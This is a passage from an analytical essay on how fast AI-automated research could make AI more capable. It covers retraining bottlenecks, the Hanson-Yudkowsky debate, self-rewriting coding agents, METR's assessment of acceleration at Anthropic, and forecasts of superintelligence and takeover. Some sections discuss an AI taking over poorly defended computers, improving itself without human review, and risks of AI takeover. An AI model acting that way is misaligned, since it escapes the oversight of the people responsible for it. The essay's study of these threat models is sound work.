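If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a 13-fold gain takes about 17 months and a 130-fold gain about 32. Getting a tenfold better model from a week-long run is therefore much harder than getting one from a run of the usual length. However, developers only have to shorten the run once. They could then put every further gain into better models and train a new one each week. To make AI ten times better every week, they would still have to find a new tenfold gain each week.

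The training runs needed to reach a given capability have become shorter. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, so a run that took a week in 2019 would take about 15 minutes on the same hardware. But developers of leading models have lengthened their runs instead of using their gains to shorten them. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, made their reinforcement learning four times as fast, then used the speedup to run it for longer and get a better model.

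Developers might choose shorter training runs if progress were much faster. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a run that starts later can use better algorithms and chips and overtake the earlier one. The central estimate, 8.6 months, fits the rule that the best length is 1 ÷ *g*, where *g* is the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is about 1.4, so *g* is 1.4 per year, and a year divided by 1.4 is 8.6 months.

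If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same rule would give a best length of about 32 days for a training run. If they improved tenfold every week, it would be three days. This supports Eth and Davidson's point that the length of a run is partly a choice, and that faster progress would push companies towards short runs. It doesn't show that a three-day run would be possible or would produce a good enough model.

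### What else would have to shrink?

A company could also shorten a run without discovering a better algorithm, by using more chips. If they shared the work perfectly, 100,000 chips could have trained the Olmo 3 base model in about ten hours. According to Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs accounted for less than 10 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, so all of its research chips could have done the year's final runs in roughly five weeks. The search for new algorithms would have had to stop during those weeks, because it uses the same chips.

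The main technical obstacle is the sequential nature of training, in which each step adjusts the parameters that the previous step produced. Extra chips can divide up the work within a step, but they can't start the next step early. The same limit applies to an efficiency gain that makes each step smaller instead of reducing the number of steps. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread the work over enough chips.

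Pretraining is only one part of a round. Even if Olmo 3's main pretraining stage had taken no time, the remaining stages would have taken 11.5 days. Some of that time went to repeating post-training stages with different settings, which a company with more chips could do in parallel. Liu and colleagues warn that each new system may take more resources to check, and that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation shorter.

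Davidson's research note estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration of progress. It starts from a guess that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling. The pace of progress then doubles after about six software doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

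Retraining has a larger effect if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software efficiency, and retraining adds one more, for a total of 3.6. In the earlier calculation, the first tenfold gain within a week would then begin about 25 months after full automation instead of 18.6, and only after efficiency had risen about 1.4 million-fold instead of 20,000-fold.

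Both calculations assume that training runs get shorter in step with the acceleration. Davidson also built a model in which full automation arrives while runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half of the compute then goes on finding better algorithms and half on retraining. The table gives the months until the model reaches infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
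|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long here, rather than 20 per cent longer. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if the first run takes 100 days, unless gains that need no retraining are large. The last column looks like the better guide for now, because leading training runs have been getting longer. That could change if companies start shortening their runs before they fully automate research.

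Even this model probably understates the delay near the end, because it assumes the AI is retrained continually instead of in separate rounds. That assumption is also why the model can still reach infinity, which Ord's theorem rules out if rounds have a minimum length. Eth and Davidson concede that developers may not be able to keep shortening training runs while progress accelerates, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as training would limit progress. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

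In another respect, Davidson's model may underestimate the speed of progress, because it leaves out better scaffolds, faster inference and other changes that take effect without a new base model. Davidson accepts that progress could be very fast without retraining from scratch if those gains were large enough.

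## Could it happen in minutes if no human takes part?

A new scaffold or faster inference code can start working within minutes, because nobody has to train a model first. But in the classic argument for an extremely sudden jump, which is older than language models, the AI is a program that understands its own code and rewrites it without waiting for people.

### The classic argument

Yudkowsky developed this argument in late 2008, in a series of blog posts debating Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant that one AI would leave the rest of the world behind.

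Part of the argument for a jump within minutes is that processors run much faster than neurons. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor already carried out 2 billion steps a second. In ten minutes such a processor performs about 10¹² steps, which a neuron would need almost 400 years to match. But a single step does very little, and a large language model needs billions of calculations for each word it produces, so those ten minutes aren't equivalent to 400 years of thought.

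The next part is about access to the machinery of thought. People invented writing, science and computers, but they did it all with the same kind of brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code could improve the thing that makes the improvements. *Hard Takeoff* compares this to a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the earnings *y* grow in a straight line. If the owner reinvests it, they compound:

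interest spent: *y* = *m* × *t*

interest reinvested: d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*, so *y* = *e*^(*m* × *t*)

The comparison explains why growth might speed up, but it doesn't give a value for *m*, as one reader of the post objected. A tenfold gain takes 23 years if *m* is 0.1 per year, but ten minutes if *m* is 0.23 per minute.

Yudkowsky also expected an AI to get more hardware quickly, by renting it or taking over poorly defended computers. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in 5 million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. In one of his examples, an AI needs 50 years to make the improvements it has already identified, and 10,000 times the computing power makes it ten times as fast. Those improvements would still take five years, unless the early ones sped up the later ones.

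Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would either peter out or explode, because only an unlikely balance of forces would keep it at a pace people find normal. Another reader replied that someone who can't predict the course of an explosion can't rule out that it takes six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can predict that an outcome will fall outside a narrow range without knowing what it will be. That is fair, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion within minutes. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that his core argument would still hold if the explosion took two years.

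In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff includes one that lasts minutes. He expected improvement to speed up after a "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he also expected success to attract investment, and further improvement to become easier. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but a moderate takeoff can last years, so this doesn't show that he expected one within minutes.

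### Hanson's reply

Hanson argued that capable systems depend on a very large number of separate improvements, and that no single project can make them all quickly. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team had a big head start on perhaps the most important invention of the century, yet its tools did not make it extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

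He made the same point about cities. New York is valuable because of how its parts fit together, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to design one that is suddenly far better. Hanson thought the same was true of minds. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he compared intelligence to an economy of separate industries, where a breakthrough in one gives a firm no general lead in the others. He still held this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he argued that most of the value of tools comes from the more specific ones.

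Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never changed the brains of the people who used them. He preferred to compare humans with chimpanzees, as he later did in arguing against Christiano. He argued that if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tools, a few changes to the brain could hardly have given humans abilities in almost every field.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also explained why leaders in an economy seldom pull far ahead. Countries copy each other, so China could grow at about 8 per cent a year while Australia, already rich, grew at 3 per cent. Chimpanzees could not copy human genes, so humans kept pulling further ahead. Competitors might find an AI's improvements equally hard to copy if those improvements worked only inside that AI, or if its developers kept them secret. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson had a point about sharing, since chess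 programs improved faster once their developers published the code.

Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A model acquires nearly all of its abilities through one general learning method, much as Yudkowsky expected. During the debate Hanson defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, and that approach has not produced anything comparable. But he did so because he suspected that knowledge matters more than design. That idea has held up better, since newer data accounted for more of the recent gains than newer recipes did in Patel and Han's experiment.

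Much of the debate was about whether one AI could overpower the world. Hanson estimated this would take more than 20 orders of magnitude of growth in about a week. Yudkowsky disputed that figure and described a slower start, with some years of work before the AI reached a critical point. A single tenfold gain is far smaller than either of them had in mind, so Hanson's objection is weaker here. The objection still matters for timing, because if the gain consists of dozens of separate improvements, somebody or something has to find and test each one.

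### What fits into ten minutes

An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would do five hours of thinking in ten minutes. If 30,000 copies worked at once, they would do 150,000 hours of thinking, or about 75 working years of 2,000 hours each. These numbers are only an illustration, but they are close to Redwood Research's guess for a fully automated company.

Seventy-five years of work is more than twice the 30 person-years that Byrnes allows for turning an unimpressive new kind of AI into a superintelligent one. But no copy has more than five hours, so the group can't follow any line of thought that takes a person a week. It has to divide a problem into short parts, and many problems don't divide well.

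Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Together they played much better than the strongest of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Copies of one AI could share information far better than thousands of strangers, though they might tend to make the same mistakes.

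The computing power is more restrictive still. In ten minutes, the imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips from earlier performs 2.4 × 10²² operations. It could use them for:

- 240,000 training tests of 10¹⁷ operations, each taking one chip about four minutes;
- 24 tests of 10²¹ operations, if the chips share the work perfectly;
- less than a quarter of one test of 10²³ operations.

Even the smallest of these tests takes so long that each chip has time for only two in a row. A tenfold gain in ten minutes also requires a 10 per cent improvement every 25 seconds. AIs working at 30 times human speed would have the equivalent of twelve and a half minutes of human work to think of each change, write it, test it and install it. They would also need some of the same chips for their own thinking.

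So a tenfold gain from research done entirely within those ten minutes looks close to impossible for the methods used to train current models. It is more conceivable for work that can be tested very quickly, such as speeding up inference code that nobody has optimised yet. The AIs could also install a method they had found earlier. If it made inference ten times as efficient, a company might have ten times as many copies running a few minutes later, though the search for the method might have taken months.

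### Systems that already rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes close to the classic picture of an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code. It starts with a coding agent made of a language model and a scaffold. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and has it study its own failures and edit its own scaffold. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works.

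The first agent solved 20 per cent of a set of problems from SWE-bench, which uses real faults in published software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents had given themselves, for example, better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions, but the underlying model stayed the same.

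A round took about four hours on average. To fit all 80 into ten minutes, each would have to take 7.5 seconds, which is about 2,000 times faster. Even then, the result would be well short of a tenfold gain in effective compute. Newer models have scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench with very simple scaffolds, so replacing the model achieved more than rewriting the program around it.

A scaffold mostly helps a model use abilities it already has, which is one reason to expect such gains to level off. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the scaffold lets it try *n* times and always recognises a correct answer. The chance of success is then

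1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 20 per cent, five attempts raise the chance to 67 per cent and 20 raise it to 99 per cent, so further attempts add almost nothing. If *p* is zero, more attempts don't help. Better tools and instructions can raise *p* for some problems, but the fixed model also has to produce them, and it will probably find the most obvious ones first.

In 2008, a reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* suspected that a real AI's program code would be short and already well optimised, while its abilities would be stored in a vast network of learned numbers. This describes current language models well. An AI can easily read the program that runs it, but nobody knows how to make a model generally smarter by editing its billions of parameters directly. Access to its own code therefore gives an AI much less power than Yudkowsky imagined.

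An agent can also score higher without getting better at improving itself, as Liu and colleagues point out. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from October 2025, addressed a related problem, which was that the agents with the best scores did not always have the descendants that improved most. It chose agents by the success of their descendants instead. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, made the procedure for proposing changes editable too. Some of the resulting improvements, such as a memory of earlier attempts, also helped with other kinds of task. The system did get better at improving itself, but within the limits of a fixed model.

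To avoid levelling off, the loop would probably have to change the model as well as the scaffold. Liu and colleagues describe systems that do this in part. In Absolute Zero, for example, a model invents its own reasoning problems, a computer checks the answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters. The problems have to keep getting harder, and the checks have to be reliable, because models that correct their own work without outside evidence sometimes make it worse. Each update also needs training time, so changing the model to avoid levelling off makes the loop slower than changing only the scaffold. A model that could learn permanently from each task while it was running would avoid this trade-off.

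### Do brains and chips leave enough room?

In 2023 Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics chips and neural networks, argued that the human brain is already close to the practical limit for the kind of computing it does. He was disputing Yudkowsky's suggestion that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows.

The calculation assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second at its connections on about 10 watts, which is 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which Cannell considers too little for any ordinary computer to perform such an operation reliably. Exotic designs that avoid erasing information could in theory use less, but they would probably be large, slow or very expensive. On this view, an AI can't become vastly more capable overnight by inventing far more efficient hardware.

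That leaves the chips that already exist. Cannell assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations, and that the world had at most a million high-end AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Using all of them, one training run would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours, and Cannell expected each further step in ability to need about ten times as much computation. The stock of chips has grown a lot since then. If it doubled every seven months, it is now about 70 times as large, and the same run would take between 15 seconds and 24 minutes. But that speed would require one AI to control every such chip in the world and link them perfectly. The imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips would need between seven hours and 29 days for the same run.

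Cannell also doubted that much better software was waiting to be found, since evolution and human researchers had both arrived at large neural networks. Programmers tend to reach the limits of new hardware quickly, too. Each generation of game consoles allowed new techniques, and within a few years the best programmers were getting nearly all the performance the hardware could deliver.

The main counter-argument is that energy per operation is a poor measure of what the operations achieve. One reader pointed out that Einstein's brain used about as much power as anyone else's but produced far more science. Another noted that animal brains are presumably efficient too, so by the same reasoning humans could not have pulled far ahead of other animals. Cannell replied that humans pulled ahead by developing language and culture, which could only happen once. Critics answered that AIs might make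 a similar leap, because they can copy everything one of them has learned, whereas people pass on only what they can put into words.

The counter-argument seems right about how much room for improvement there is. It doesn't show that anyone could make those improvements quickly, because knowing that Einstein existed isn't enough for a computer to work out how to get from an average scientist to Einstein. Cannell's hardware calculation is therefore a good argument against a millionfold gain in days, but a weak one against a single tenfold gain. One reader who accepted much of the case still expected software to improve about a hundredfold in 6 to 12 months.

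### How much of the delay comes from people?

Small delays can greatly slow a process that feeds on itself. Yudkowsky's example is the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the same growth per generation had not depended on those neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

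People could slow AI research as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers working with much older or much newer computers. He guessed that chip performance, which doubled every 18 months, would double every 19 months with the older computers and every 17 with the newer ones, because theOngineers' computers weren't their main constraint. If AI systems did the engineers' thinking, faster computers would speed up the work far more.

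How much time a company would save depends on what else it has to wait for. The table assumes that every round includes a one-day wait for people to review and approve a change.

| Work in one round | Time without people | Speed-up from removing the one-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Test a faster kernel | 1 minute | 1,400× |
| Train a small model, as in Karpathy's experiment | 5 minutes | 290× |
| Rewrite and test a scaffold, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 4 hours | 7× |
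| Post-train a model, as for Olmo 3 | 9 days | 1.1× |
| Pretrain a leading model | 90 days | 1.01× |

Removing people therefore helps most with small, quick tests, and developers have already automated many of those. Karpathy's agent, for example, worked for two days without waiting for anyone's approval, but shortened training time by only about a tenth.

Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a field's equipment sits idle at night to tell whether researchers' time limits its progress. Most laboratories close at night because their researchers need sleep, so the researchers' time must be the limit. Telescopes and particle accelerators run whenever they can because the equipment is scarcer. By this test, equipment already partly limits AI research. Its chips run through the night, and OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for the ones that became free in August 2026.

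Human involvement adds some delay, though approval can be nearly instant if people agree on the rules beforehand. People also catch mistakes and choose what to aim for. Liu and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate from round to round, and that changing one part of a system can damage another. An unattended loop would have to find these problems itself, which takes more tests and more time. Jaffe and Sherburn's small test with hidden scores hints that models do research less efficiently when they have to devise their own measure of progress. A company could save a day per round by leaving people out, but lose weeks if the system optimizes for the wrong score.

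The difference between a week and ten minutes may matter less than it seems for anyone hoping to intervene. Yudkowsky estimates that governments react within weeks or months, and individuals within minutes or seconds. A jump that took a week would be too fast for most governments, but the staff running the system would have time to notice and switch it off.

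## Is AI research already speeding up, and what do forecasters conclude?

AI systems already do part of the research at leading AI companies. If their work has begun to speed up that research, companies should be improving their models faster now than they did two years ago.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About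 Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

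*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points to the original index. If Anthropic's version uses a similar scale, the company's effective compute now grows tenfold roughly every six months, counting both growth in training compute and better software.

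The shape of the graph is open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay finds that a step plus a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, fits the data quite well. A step could come from one unusually good model, so only a lasting change in slope would suggest that research itself has become faster.

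METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the total pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

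Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. The benchmark trend is public, but readers have to rely on METR for the 80 per cent figure. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

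METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding matters most for a much larger jump, but it has the same problem, because the details of the bottlenecks are among the things Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning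 threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### What the companies count

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

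OpenAI instead measures how many tasks its agents complete. They finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, Udinmwen reports. But they often failed on complex inference code. This counts against a jump in capability within days, which would depend heavily on improvements that need no retraining, such as better inference code.

Neither percentage measures research speed. If AI did 46 per cent of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research would be 1.9 times as fast. At 26 per cent, it would be 1.35 times as fast. But OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents, and the agents also take time to do them.

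OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Agents that need correcting partway through a task can still save people hours of work, but they can't take part in a loop that runs in minutes without people.

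Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Code output can be measured without surveys, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents have made each researcher more than twice as productive. The argument also assumes that the new code is as good as the old code and isn't longer than necessary. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

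### Are discoveries arriving faster?

If AI has become good at searching, public records of discoveries should show it. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms and looked for a change of pace around the start of 2026.

The biggest change was in computer security. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. The count for the encryption software OpenSSL rose from six in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Many of curl's flaws were minor, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly.

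Mathematics probably sped up too, but this is harder to measure. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but that doesn't measure their quality. METR checked five established lists of open problems, found three problems that AI had helped solve in 2026, and called this weak evidence. The evidence would look stronger now, because METR did its count before an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in October.

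METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, which is the field that matters here. It followed seven long-running records, and most of them keep the hardware fixed, so they measure almost exactly the kind of progress that a software jump would need:

- In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five credited contributions, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress.
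- In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. Earlier human improvements had been as large.
- Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. None of the gain is credited to AI.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, became 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025.

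METR calls the result "somewhat of a puzzle", since researchers had reported AI systems beating the best known solutions to every optimisation problem they tried. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in model use for this work. Another is that companies have good reason to keep any better training methods they discover secret. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help outsiders develop leading AI models.

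These records may also understate what AI can do, because people have spent years improving Stockfish and the fastest training programs, and there may be few easy gains left. A search might do much better on a company's newer, messier code. But with a tenfold gain every week, that code would soon be well optimised too, and the public records are the best available guide to how much AI can improve well-optimised code.

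### A bend in the benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at benchmark results from all the leading developers. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then tested how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

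A feedback loop is an unlikely cause of this first acceleration, because reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI contributed little to AI research. More likely, people found a new way to train models, which kept producing gains for some time. This is an example of one discovery speeding up progress without a feedback loop, and it took well over a year to have its full effect.

This also complicates METR's comparison. Its earlier period includes months before Anthropic had reasoning models, so progress at the start may have been unusually slow. But the jump when those models arrived would have made the earlier period look faster. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration may be lower than its estimate.

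The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which tests machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A November update to METR's own benchmark also suggests this narrowness, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

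### What a doubled pace can tell us

At twice the old rate of software progress, a tenfold gain takes seven and a half months. Shortening that to a week would require the pace to double five more times. By itself, METR's estimate therefore strongly supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but it gives very little support to the claim that better algorithms could make AI far more capable within weeks or days.

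However, an explosive process would also look modest for most of its course. In the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use, if progress accelerates at all, it reaches infinity at some time *T*. The pace at any earlier time *t*, compared with the pace at the start, is

pace = 1 ÷ (1 − *t* ÷ *T*)

| Share of the time already gone | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1× |
| 50% | 2× |
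| 75% | 4× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 98.5% | 65× |

Such a process takes half its total duration to double its original pace. It becomes fast enough for a tenfold gain in a week only in the last 1.5 per cent of its duration.

We can't tell from the published estimate whether Anthropic is on a curve like this, because the estimate is one average slope for a whole year. If the pace stepped up to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there, it would still be 1.9 times the old pace a year later. If it instead followed the curve from the same month, with the same average over the year, it would be more than four times the old pace by October 2026 and would reach infinity less than four months later. Scores from several models released close together would help distinguish the two cases, but random variation between models could easily hide the difference.

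### From twice the pace to superintelligence in a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, published the boldest reading of it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She writes in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She builds her case by working backwards from the doubled pace to the amount of help researchers must be getting.

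The first step separates software from chips. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. If the overall pace doubles while compute grows no faster than before, software progress must be three times as fast. Because AI may be responsible for only part of that change, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

The second step separates the contribution of researchers from that of experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, with progress proportional to the square root of their product, which implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Under this assumption, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double software progress through labour alone, and nine times as productive to triple it.

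Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about tenfold, meaning that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about twelvefold, though such self-reports have been unreliable.

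The answer depends on the elasticity assumed in the second step. At 0.8, tripling software progress would take about 14 times the labour instead of nine, and at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double it. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the shortage of compute for experiments can't yet be as severe as in the most pessimistic estimates. This inference is weaker if AI has mainly helped people choose better experiments, since that saves compute as well as labour.

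A tenfold gain in productivity would lead to superintelligence within a year only if several other conditions were met. Each improvement in AI would have to keep making researchers more productive, by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The parts of research that AI still does badly, such as choosing directions and designing tests, must not limit overall progress. The benchmark trend would also have to carry over to real research. Cotra acknowledges with the word "naive" that the calculation simply continues a trend.

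It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers in September to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer after a security incident. A two-week pause hardly matters to a forecast for 2030, but it would last longer than a jump in capability that takes days.

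Even if the extrapolation were right, it would not by itself imply a tenfold gain within a week. Superintelligence could arrive after a year of gains that each took a month or two. On the curve described above, with an average of 1.9 over the first year, progress would be fast enough for a tenfold gain in a week only in about the last seven days.

### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates are often predicting different things. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

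Paul Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in November 2026. A takeover wouldn't require a sudden jump in capability, because AI systems that improved tenfold every few months could also become dangerous. Christiano has long expected slower versions of any intelligence explosion to come before faster ones.

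Ege Erdil is more sceptical about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Such an explosion could still take many months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closest to predicting a jump within days. In its scenario *AI 2027*, an AI system speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold by September 2027. Starting from the usual rate of a tenfold gain every 15 months, that would mean one every nine days. But *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events in detail, and some of its authors expected things to take longer. METR's *Notes* list a simpler model, based on the AI Futures Project's later work, that in February 2026 predicted 99 per cent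 automation of AI research in about 2032.

Progress has since been faster than some forecasters expected. Mowshowitz considers METR's doubled pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

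| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Todd's extrapolation | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | Algorithmic progress 50 times as fast | September 2027 in the scenario |
| Erdil | Explosion leading to AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
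| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Simplified AI Futures model | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Among these forecasts, only *AI 2027* and about a tenth of Davidson and Houlden's simulations give a speed close to a tenfold gain within days. None of the forecasts in the table describes a tenfold gain within minutes.

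### Early signs

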